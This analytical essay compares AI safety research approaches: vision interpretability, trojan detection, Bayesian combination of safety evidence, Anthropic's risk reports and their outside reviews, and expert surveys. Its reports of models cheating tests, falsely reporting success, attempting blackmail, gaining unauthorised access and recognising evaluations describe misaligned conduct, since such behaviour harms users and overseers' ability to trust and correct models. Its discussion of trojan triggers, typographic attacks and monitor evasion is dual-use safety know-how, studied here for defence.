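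One way to test such a reading is to rebuild the circuit by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes doing this for a simpler circuit, one that detects curves. The researchers used their understanding of it to set the weights of a new network, and the handmade neurons responded to curves of many sizes and orientations roughly as the original ones did. This is a demanding test of understanding, but it doesn't show that the understanding is useful.

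### The Spider-Man neuron

OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) applied the same techniques to CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. One neuron responded to a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Gabriel Goh, who led the research, was the first to notice neurons of this kind.

The discovery led the researchers to a weakness in CLIP. Another neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so they could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to the picture. Photographs of handwritten text often caused misclassifications too. They also found a neuron that associated the Middle East with terrorism, and one that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Their account of the model was far from complete. For example, CLIP could often recognise photographs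 taken in San Francisco, but they never found a San Francisco neuron.

Two more recent projects try to fix the weakness. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces CLIP's reading to attention heads, which move information between parts of an image. These heads are mostly in the second half of the network, and the method stops a selected group of them from contributing to the model's summary of the image. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also mutes heads that are sensitive to writing. These heads respond to the look of writing in general, since scrambled letters affect them much as real words do. Muting them therefore makes the model somewhat worse at reading genuine signs, and nobody has yet measured by how much. The evaluation also leaves out handwriting, which worked very well as an attack in 2021.

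### Flaws planted in image classifiers

The discovery of CLIP's weakness was lucky in that nobody knew beforehand what the tools should find. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues instead planted 12 known flaws in a classifier and tested whether interpretability tools helped people find them. The flaws were trojans, which cause a wrong answer when a picture has a particular trigger. Any picture with a smiley-face patch was classified as a bullfrog, and many pictures containing a fork were classified as a cicada. Other triggers were styles applied to the whole picture, such as a jelly-bean texture.

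The researchers first tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that matter most to the classifier's answer. Even when given pictures that contained the trigger, most of the tools struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector.

Nine other tools did not need such pictures, because they generate images that push the classifier towards a chosen label. The researchers showed the results to 1,000 people, who picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and people who saw the best tool's images chose correctly 49% of the time. No tool worked for the style triggers. The test may also have been easier than real debugging, because training on trojans creates an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, and real bugs don't come with a list of eight candidates.

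A competition the following year asked entrants to identify four secret triggers without the list. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that two of the five entries identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Another part of the competition produced a new record on the original test, but style triggers remained unsolved. The automated version of one successful entry looked for concepts that mattered to the flawed classifier but not to an ordinary one. This works well if a clean version of the model exists, but a developer whose only model has picked up a flaw by accident has nothing to compare it with.

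In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent to investigate 130 image-recognition systems that depended on something they shouldn't, such as a beach behind a bird. The agent guesses what a system relies on, generates and edits pictures to test the guess, and starts again if its explanation predicts new results badly. When the dependence was strong, a judge preferred the agent's explanations to those of simpler methods about 60% of the time, a modest advantage. The agent found both attributes in four cases out of five when a system needed the two together, but in only one out of five when either was enough, perhaps because it stopped after finding the first.

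It also found dependencies in widely used models. CLIP recognised teachers partly by their classrooms, and a version of YOLOv8 meant for self-driving cars relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues set out only to reveal such dependencies, not to measure the harm, such as how often YOLOv8 misses people who cross elsewhere.

The agent did all this by feeding pictures to the models and looking at their scores, without examining their internals. So the newest of these tests is a success for black-box investigation. But it can't show that tools for reading internals would have done worse. Each of the 130 systems joins an object detector to a separate attribute detector that lowers the object detector's score, so no single network contains a learned flaw for such tools to find.

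### Whether larger vision models became easier to read

Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team and later helped found Anthropic, once expected models to become clearer as they grew. If they did, results on old classifiers would understate what interpretability could do later. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another writer's account of his thinking in 2019, explains that weak models rely on confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones. Stronger models should have crisper concepts until they reach roughly human level, after which their concepts might stay crisp but become alien.

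Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether scale makes vision models easier to interpret, using nine models and more than 130,000 human responses. Participants saw pictures that strongly or weakly activated a unit of the network, then guessed which of two new pictures would activate it more. When the examples were real photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% by chance. They did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and slightly worse on the two newest designs.

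Even the 80% overstates how interpretable the models are, because the two new pictures were the most extreme ones available. When the researchers used slightly less extreme pictures for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the examples were artificial images.

This is evidence against the hope that scale makes individual units clearer, at least for models between 7 million and 89 million parameters. It is weaker evidence against Olah's prediction about concepts. If networks store features in superposition, single neurons could stay hard to interpret while the concepts improved, and the improvement would be visible only in directions that combine many neurons.

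### The case for giving it less weight

The argument has four premises, and someone could accept some of them without the others:

- The failures that safety researchers fear most involve agents that use language to plan, persuade and deceive.
- Findings about image models rarely change a deployed system.
- Methods that work on image models may not work on language models.
- Interpretability of this kind has not proved useful in any domain.

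The premise about language is fairly strong. Blackmail and attacks on other people's code, both of which Claude models have attempted in tests, require an agent that can form a plan and write, and an image classifier does neither. A flaw in a pedestrian detector could kill many people if every car of one make shared it, but the developers don't have to worry that the detector will hide the flaw from them.

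*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argues that several projects that had automatically labelled the neurons of vision models had not changed how people make vision systems more robust in practice. The CLIP defences partly answer this critique because they use knowledge of a circuit to change a model's behaviour, but their publication doesn't mean that anyone has deployed them.

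The best evidence on whether techniques transfer between domains comes from a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It paid teams to detect trojans, a form of sabotage in which a trigger makes a model give wrong answers, first in image models and later in language models and other systems. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that a technique that works well in one domain often fails in another. Even when the general idea carried over, the teams needed significant work to adapt it. The most successful approach works backwards from a model's wrong answers to the trigger. Traditional detection is infeasible in large language models because there are so many possible inputs and the triggers can be subtle, such as the context of a conversation. These tools were for detecting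 one kind of sabotage, so their difficulties don't settle whether broader ideas about networks carry over.

### Greenblatt's fusion plants

The premise about usefulness comes from a 2024 online exchange. Sonia Joseph, who works on interpreting vision models, argued that building up interpretability research outside language was crucial for safety because advanced AI will handle images and other kinds of data as well as language. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied that it was odd to call this crucial when mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations, had not yet done anything really useful in any domain.

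He compared the case for studying vision models to saying that fusion research can't look only at the United States because power plants will have to be built in many countries. They will, but the main obstacle is getting a fusion plant to work at all. He saw no reason to expect a method that solved the problem for language to fail for images, though he thought it sensible to check.

Greenblatt called work on several kinds of model a reasonable way to diversify, and said it was fine for a field to have no useful applications yet. His standard was that a method should beat existing methods at some specific task, at least in a test. He thought interpretability in the broad sense often met this standard, but mechanistic interpretability almost never did.

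Someone on Joseph's side answered that the aim is to explain how models work rather than to achieve the best performance, and that interpretability had already explained how language models learn from examples in a prompt. Greenblatt doubted this, and another participant was also still confused about how models do it. Greenblatt also argued that a field meant to eventually do something useful, such as detect misalignment in very powerful systems, should try to solve similar problems now.

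His premise would be too strong today, because Anthropic has used descriptions of a model's internal activity to find the training data behind a fault, and it runs monitors based on such tools. Whether these tools count as mechanistic is doubtful, since describing what a model is representing doesn't explain how it computes the answer. These successes are also with language models, so they make interpretability as a whole look better but leave vision work further behind. They give researchers a better reason to work on vision models than there was in 2024, but that work would mostly copy methods developed for language models.

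### What images might teach

Another participant in the exchange thought people should do more interpretability on image models because some insights might apply to every kind of network but be easier to discover in images.

One advantage of vision models is their size. An image generator is far smaller than a language model that does something comparably impressive. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, is capable but tiny by the standards of language models, and the part of it that compresses and restores images is smaller still. Size matters because researchers have fully explained only small parts of neural networks. In the 2021 interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah put the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood at about 50,000 parameters, at a time when the largest language models had hundreds of billions, more than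 a million times as many.

Researchers also often know what an image model's output should be. An image autoencoder should reproduce its input exactly. Other networks learn a three-dimensional scene, and if the scene came from modelling software, researchers can look up the right answer at any point in it. For language models, nobody knows the exact ideal output. A good model should give "door" a high probability after "She opened the", but the ideal figure could be 30% or 45%. If a circuit moves the probability from 35% to 38%, researchers can say the change looks sensible, but not whether it made the model more accurate.

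The most interesting reason is that images make it hard to overlook concepts that have no names. Researchers who study language models tend to pick a concept that people already have, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and look for the circuit that handles it. They also tend to call a feature interpretable when it matches something familiar. But language models may owe much of their ability to useful categories that no one has named, and researchers who look only for familiar ones will treat the rest as noise. Anyone who studies the output of an image generator will notice that it has mastered many effects of light and texture, most of which they can't name.

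This favours some vision research over the rest. The participant was thinking mainly of models that generate or reconstruct images. Most of the work described above is on classifiers, which learn from labels that people chose, so finding floppy-ear detectors in them is less surprising.

Joseph also suggested that vision may be the more general problem, with language as a special case. In her view, language is a layer on top of perception that culture has already divided into convenient categories, so interpretability researchers who start with language have an easier task. Future systems might take in data for which people have no vocabulary, comparable to the magnetic fields turtles use to navigate, and might divide up the world in ways that seem arbitrary to us.

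Joseph contrasted CLIP, which learns from captions, with DINO, a vision model that learns from images alone. DINO may be freer of human biases but harder to understand. A fixed vocabulary can also produce poor labels. One classifier labelled a picture of children playing with a lion "abaya", a kind of robe, because it had only ImageNet's 1,000 categories to choose from. Joseph would like a mathematical description of how a model maps words onto images, so that people could edit the mapping, for instance to stop an image generator from adding salads to pictures of women. She called these ideas intuitions that she had yet to formalise.

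Anthropic's current approach translates a language model's internal activity into ordinary text. If the model's most important concepts have no names, the translation may replace them with the nearest familiar idea, and a reader might not notice. This is a reason to study unnamed concepts in some kind of model, but it doesn't show that lessons from vision models would carry over to a language model's unnamed concepts, and so far nobody seems to have an example of one that did.

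### What language research took from vision

Language-model researchers mainly inherited a way of thinking from vision interpretability. *Zoom In* proposed that features correspond to directions in a network's activity, that circuits connect them, and that similar features form in different networks. The evidence for the last claim was anecdotal at the time and covered only a few simple visual features. Language researchers now use the same vocabulary. Steering treats a concept as a direction, and sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition.

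Auditing games also go back to this period. In the version Olah's team used in 2019, one researcher altered an image classifier, perhaps to make it label pictures containing both a cat and a dog as rifles. Another researcher had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes. The 2025 game with a hidden objective has the same structure, but the players investigate a language model and look for a motive instead of a wrong label.

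Vision research has probably helped shape safety work on language models, though it is hard to say how much credit it deserves. Superposition occurs in language models too, and someone might have discovered it there a few years later. Vision research also contributed mostly questions and concepts. Sparse autoencoders, the most ambitious tool to come out of them, have had a disappointing record against simple baselines. Language models now contribute to vision research as well, since the agent that examined the 130 vision systems was built on one.

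### Agents that look at screens

The premise that the worst failures involve language is a weaker reason to discount vision research when the agent that plans can also see. An agent that operates a computer from screenshots takes in text as part of an image, and an attacker might put instructions there. CLIP only matches pictures with captions and takes no actions, so its confusion over dollar signs is only suggestive evidence about such agents, but it does show that text in an image can override the rest of what a model sees.

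The existing repair, muting the heads that read text, is tolerable in a system that identifies dogs, but it would make such an agent useless because the agent has to read its screen. The agent needs to read the words without obeying them. That looks more like a problem of judgement than of perception, and developers would probably try behavioural fine-tuning first.

Perception matters more in robots. A robot that recognised people partly by their surroundings could injure someone even if its language model behaved well. A finding like the one about crosswalks is therefore directly relevant to preventing harm, even if it doesn't transfer to language. Both cases give a much stronger reason to study vision inside the agents that people will use than to study another circuit in a classifier from 2014.

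### From a result to lower risk

Compared step by step, the two kinds of research are strong in different places:

| Step | Behavioural fine-tuning | Interpreting a vision model |
|---|---|---|
| The result reaches a deployed model | The changed model is itself the result, and companies release such models | Someone has to turn the finding into a repair, a restriction or a decision not to release |
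| The model behaves better in use | Often measurable, though a model may recognise the test | CLIP defences resist misleading text, at some cost in reading |
| Severe risk falls | Only if training also changes rare, high-stakes behaviour | Direct for some cars and robots; for language agents, it depends on transfer |

Fine-tuning is clearly ahead on deployment and behaviour. Its weak point is severe risk, for a reason that Olah and his co-authors gave before RLHF was common in chatbots. Human feedback can't easily correct a problem that doesn't appear while people are giving the feedback. The planted trojans show how easily that happens. Casper and colleagues put most of their triggers in about one training picture in 3,000, and the classifier's accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 2.9 points. If a trigger is equally rare in use, someone who checks 500 random answers will probably never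 meet it:

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3000}\right)^{500} \approx 0.85$$

A tool that works backwards from a wrong answer can be used to search for the trigger before it appears in use. This is the best argument that interpretability could support a claim about severe risk that ordinary feedback can't. At present it is mostly a hope, since the tools missed every style trigger. Finding a trojan also doesn't remove it, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because developers can't be sure that nothing remains.

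Olah also suggested combining the two approaches by letting people use interpretability tools to give feedback on how a model reaches its decisions, as well as on the decisions themselves. He and his co-authors acknowledged the danger that the model would learn to look good when people inspect it with the tools.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fine-tuning result has a 90% chance of reaching a deployed model and, if it does, an 80% chance of improving behaviour there, while the chances for a vision result are 10% and 50%. Fine-tuning then succeeds 72% of the time and vision work 5%, so a vision result would have to prevent more than 14 times as much severe harm per success to be worth more. That would be very hard if the fine-tuning makes an agent honest about security holes in its code. But fine-tuning that only makes a chatbot's answers more pleasant may prevent no severe harm, and discovering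 that a car's detector misses people away from crosswalks would easily be worth more.

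## Combining many results into one judgement of risk

A company deciding whether to release a model has to judge, from everything it knows, how likely the model is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues call this an overall safety assessment. The term covers a formal report, a collection of experiments, or one person's considered opinion.

A single result is rarely enough to judge risk, because it usually has another explanation. When UK AISI gave Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 opportunities to sabotage research, none of them did. AISI called this encouraging, but warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when it is confident of success, and that the tests might not catch such a model.

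Other kinds of evidence have different gaps. Internal measurements depend less on what a model's behaviour reveals, but researchers can misread them. An audit that finds nothing may have used the wrong tools. Evidence from deployment involves real stakes, but only those that models already face, and it depends on somebody noticing when things go wrong. An overall assessment combines these sources in the hope that one will reveal a problem the others miss.

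### Five results at three to one

The usual way to combine evidence is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \prod_i \frac{P(\text{result}_i \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{result}_i \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

Suppose an assessor starts at even odds that a model is safe, and then sees five good results, each three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. Multiplying the five ratios gives odds of 3⁵, or 243 to 1, that the model is safe, which is a probability of 99.6%.

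This is valid only if the results are independent given the model's safety, meaning that someone who already knew whether the model was safe could not use one result to help predict the others. But all five might rest on one assumption, such as that the model acts the same way in tests as in use. If the five are always right or wrong together, the last four add no evidence to the first, and the odds that the model is safe are 3 to 1, or 75%. The chance that it is unsafe is then 25%, about 60 times what the assessor thought.

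Real evidence usually falls between these extremes. Suppose a safe model passes every test, while an unsafe one has a 20% chance of recognising the whole family of tests and passing them all. If it doesn't recognise them, it passes each with a chance of one in six. Its overall chance of passing one test is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6, or a third, so one pass still counts 3 to 1. After *n* passes, the odds are

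$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8\,(1/6)^n}$$

Suppose we then add a weaker method with unrelated flaws, which an unsafe model passes half the time. A pass on this method favours safety by only 2 to 1.

| Evidence | Odds if all independent | Odds with the 20% shared weakness | Odds if the similar tests stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 test | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 similar tests | 9 | 4.50 | 3 |
| 4 similar tests | 81 | 4.98 | 3 |
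| 5 similar tests | 243 | 5.00 | 3 |
| 4 similar tests and the weaker method | 162 | 9.97 | 6 |

With the shared weakness, the fifth test leaves the probability of safety at about 83%, while the weaker method raises it to 91%. If everything were independent, the fifth test would be the better choice.

More tests of the same kind cannot raise the odds that the model is safe above 5 to 1, because an unsafe model has a 20% chance of recognising the tests and passing them all. If researchers could show that this chance was only 2%, the limit would rise to 50 to 1. An interpretability result may therefore be more useful as support for the behavioural tests than as one more test.

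Interpretability results are not automatically independent, though. The readings of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 that cheema discusses came from transcripts of Anthropic's behavioural audit, so they miss any situation the audit's scenarios leave out.

### How sound results can support a false conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are bad at the judgements this arithmetic requires. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Others, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, have no clear criteria but are easy to judge. Human judgement is systematically flawed on a third group, which they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed, without supporting evidence, in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light.

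An overall safety assessment depends on judging what a result on a proxy implies about a more powerful model in real use, and on combining results whose uncertainties are correlated. Misjudging what the proxy result implies makes the individual study misleading, while combining results incorrectly can make the overall conclusion wrong even if every study is correct and reports its uncertainty accurately.

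Ten papers might each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Together they would make scheming look very unlikely if they were independent, but all ten might rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

Assessors can allow for dependencies they know about. Safety engineers already map these with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how the probability of each claim depends on others. Unnoticed dependencies are harder to allow for. Groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, and new dependencies can appear suddenly. For instance, if a model learned to manipulate its own training, the conclusions of every paper that had excluded this possibility would fail at once. An assessor could rely on a few key papers for simplicity,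 but the judgement would then depend heavily on who picks them.

Bowkis and colleagues expect these problems to get worse as AI agents do more of the research. Training agents to produce work that people approve of removes the mistakes reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Later, the agents' arguments may be too alien for anyone to follow.

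Agents that share weights and training data, like those in Chen and colleagues' study, are also likely to share errors. Agents also produce more papers, which creates more hidden links between papers and leaves reviewers less time to check each one. If agents start designing the metrics too, a flaw in one metric will affect all the research that optimises for it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they do not measure how often assessments go wrong. They do cite problems in individual outputs from spring 2026. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

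Human researchers share assumptions too, and agents might make it easy to check a result by several different methods. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a body of research into a few new, highly informative studies. People could check these more easily, and there would be fewer correlations to account for.

### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic calls its published assessments "risk reports". In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman explains that the company avoids the term "safety case" because in other industries it implies rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics, which AI safety does not have.

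Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. The section on misalignment assesses whether such a model could misuse its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by undermining safety research, planting backdoors in code, or copying itself to outside computers.

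The report treats misalignment as known or unknown, and divides the unknown kind into two. Pervasive misalignment shows up across a broad range of inputs, while context-dependent misalignment needs conditions narrow enough that training and testing could miss it. For each kind *k*, the risk is a product of three factors:

$$R = \sum_k P_k \times H_k \times U_k$$

*P* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic gives verbal ratings instead of numbers:

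| Misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Not rated separately | Low | Low |

The conclusion depends most on a claim outside the formula, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment and takes this as evidence that there is little of it, which makes sense only if the models could not have hidden it. In the odds example, the claim about covert capabilities amounts to saying that the 20% is really much smaller. The report acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too.

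For example, it gives four arguments that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and the results of the alignment assessment. The first and last arguments are not fully independent, because both are reassuring only if the models involved weren't hiding anything.

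The evidence for the claim itself is that the models did poorly when asked to reason without writing anything down, keep things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, or misbehave only at chosen moments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that these are also tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise, but still thinks the claim is probably true for now. The evidence is also becoming outdated, since Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

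Interpretability has a supporting role in Anthropic's report, which relies mostly on evidence from behaviour, monitoring and past experience. None of its eight main claims about misalignment is about what researchers found inside a model. Internal readings mainly help to check whether evaluation awareness makes the behavioural tests unreliable, and Mowshowitz finds them somewhat reassuring on this point. Yet Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a model's computation that a reasonable person would object to if they fully understood it, and says such understanding might need interpretability tools that don't yet exist.

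Monitoring matters most for harm inside the company that could still be undone. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to try many times to cause such harm, that many attempts would happen where the company monitors, and that it would probably catch at least one and step in. If a monitor has an independent chance *q* of catching each of *n* attempts, its chance of catching at least one is

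$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If *q*, the monitor's chance of catching each attempt, is 10%, its chance of catching at least one of 30 independent attempts is 96%. But attempts by copies of one model probably resemble one another. If there is a 50% chance that the monitor can't detect this kind of attempt at all, its chance of catching at least one stays below 50%, however many attempts there are.

### When experience changed the rating

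Mowshowitz writes that the report's claims would support a rating of "very low" risk, but that Anthropic chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. Anthropic found the fourth later, about seven months after it happened, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Mowshowitz asks how Anthropic can be sure that it would notice a misaligned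 model when it overlooked these cases until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four is statistically compatible with a scan that catches only about 47% of incidents. Even that calculation assumes the four are independent, but they all occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so a scan that could find one would probably find the others.

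### What outside reviewers questioned

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. A February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable to a separate report on the same model. It found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in some places.

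METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company and its reviewer can therefore agree on the level of risk and still disagree about whether the next precaution is due.

The value of a review also depends on what the reviewers can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find faulty steps in its argument, but they can't easily find evidence that the company overlooked.

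In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. But readers may not see the evidence that evaluators saw. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

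The August report also includes a review by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, the review raised the concern that Anthropic's training may have been fitted to its alignment tests. That criticism is useful, but unqualified approval from Claude would have been weak evidence, because Claude and the models it reviewed come from the same developer and had similar training.

According to a post on Redwood Research's blog, current assessments aren't critical, because models at the level of Claude Mythos Preview seem unlikely on priors to cause a catastrophe. In the odds example, this means starting well above even odds. From 99 to 1, five fully correlated results would still bring the odds to 297 to 1. As models become more capable, though, the starting odds should get worse, and the judgement of risk will have to depend more on the assessment. In November, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the misalignment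 risk from Mythos 5.2 was still low, but described Anthropic's judgements at the margin as "a function of vibes".

### Measuring a technique by how it changes the assessment

One could define a technique's safety value as the change it makes to the overall assessment. This would put fine-tuning and interpretability on a common scale and give a redundant test little credit. But the credit would depend on the order in which the evidence arrived, so the first of the five similar tests would get most of it. Order matters in the same way when a laboratory adds training techniques one at a time.

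The definition also penalises bad news. The July incidents made Anthropic's rating worse, but finding them was valuable. In fact, nobody can expect a fair test to improve an assessment on average. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being safe, and it passes a test 90% of the time if it is safe and 30% of the time if it isn't. It will pass with a probability of 60%, which raises the chance that it is safe to 75%, or fail with a probability of 40%, which lowers it to 12.5%. The average is

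$$0.6 \times 75\% + 0.4 \times 12.5\% = 50\%$$

A technique that only provides information is better judged by how often it leads to a better decision. Suppose the model in the odds example has passed four similar tests, has a 17% chance of being unsafe, and will be released unless something new turns up. A fifth similar test would stop an unsafe release in about 1 in 2,300 cases, while the weaker independent method would do so in about 8% of cases.

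When a technique changes the model, the assessed risk can fall while the actual risk stays the same, for example when the model is trained on near-copies of a test. Repairing a flaw that no test measures lowers the actual risk but not the assessed risk. Judging such techniques therefore requires knowing how accurate the assessment is, and for catastrophes there are no outcomes to check it against. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on cases with known answers. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with an agent's help.

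Comparing the risk assessments of successive models doesn't show how much a technique reduced risk either. In April, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model yet, but put its overall risk higher than that of earlier models. Better alignment techniques may well have reduced the risk from Mythos Preview, but measuring the reduction would require assessing an equally capable model, used in the same way, that had been trained without them.

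## How researchers rank results and why they disagree

Laboratories rarely train a second model just to measure how much a technique reduced risk, so people deciding what to fund, study or build on rank alignment research by judgement, and they often disagree.

### What 53 experts found promising

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety work, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Most of those invited had written one of the main publications in an area. Respondents rated only the areas they knew, so each area received about five assessments on average.

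They gave each area a score from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The ranking uses the product of the two averages:

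$$\text{promise} = \text{mean importance} \times \text{mean tractability}$$

The number of raters is in brackets:

| Rank (of 76) | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
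| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 22 | Studying misalignment in model organisms | 4.07 (14) | 3.86 (14) | 15.70 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 69 | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) | 8.68 |

The exact order means little. The top area came first because three people all gave it a 5 for importance. If one of them had given it a 3, it would have come sixth.

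Within interpretability, raters agreed strongly that validating and applying the methods was worthwhile, but they disagreed about feature and circuit analysis more than about any other area except one. Its average importance of 3.43 is close to neutral, but none of its seven raters was neutral. The published mean and variance fit only two sets of ratings: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 or 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. In both, most raters thought the work was important and the rest thought it was not.

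Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a relative of RLHF in which a model does the rating, ranked near the bottom. However, O'Brien and colleagues asked what another $10 million would achieve. Companies already spend a lot on this kind of behavioural fine-tuning, so it could have prevented a good deal of harm and still be a poor use of the next grant. The survey also can't be used to compare fine-tuning with interpreting vision models, because the researchers left out 29 areas with too few ratings, including all four on systems other than language models.

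The respondents may also have favoured their own fields. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check this, and they ask readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

### Votes, papers and money

Interviews let people explain their choices. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked which research would reduce existential risk the most. Mechanistic interpretability got the most support, with six in favour and two against. Four people favoured black-box evaluations. The others did not necessarily disagree, because not every topic came up in every interview. The interviewees included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential and unusually pessimistic organisation that several of them criticised.

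The reasons interviewees gave are more useful than the count. Ajeya Cotra thought black-box evaluations "could get up to 85% of what we need", while interpretability had made little progress and might need more time than was available. Evan Hubinger thought only interpretability could show fairly reliably whether a model was deceptive. Someone could accept both claims and still not know which approach to fund, because that depends on whether 85% is enough. The interviews predate most of the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so the same people might answer differently now.

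Reviews of the field usually describe research without scoring it, but readers can count the papers. In Arb Research's 2025 review, the page on *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 44 papers on sparse coding, the approach behind SAEs, and three on pragmatic interpretability. Yet pragmatic interpretability is the agenda that aims for tools with an immediate, measurable effect on safety problems, according to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025). The counts reflect both what researchers worked on and what is easy to publish, and Arb Research admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems".

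Citations have a similar weakness. A paper reporting that SAEs performed worse than a linear probe will normally cite the papers that introduced SAEs, which raises their citation counts.

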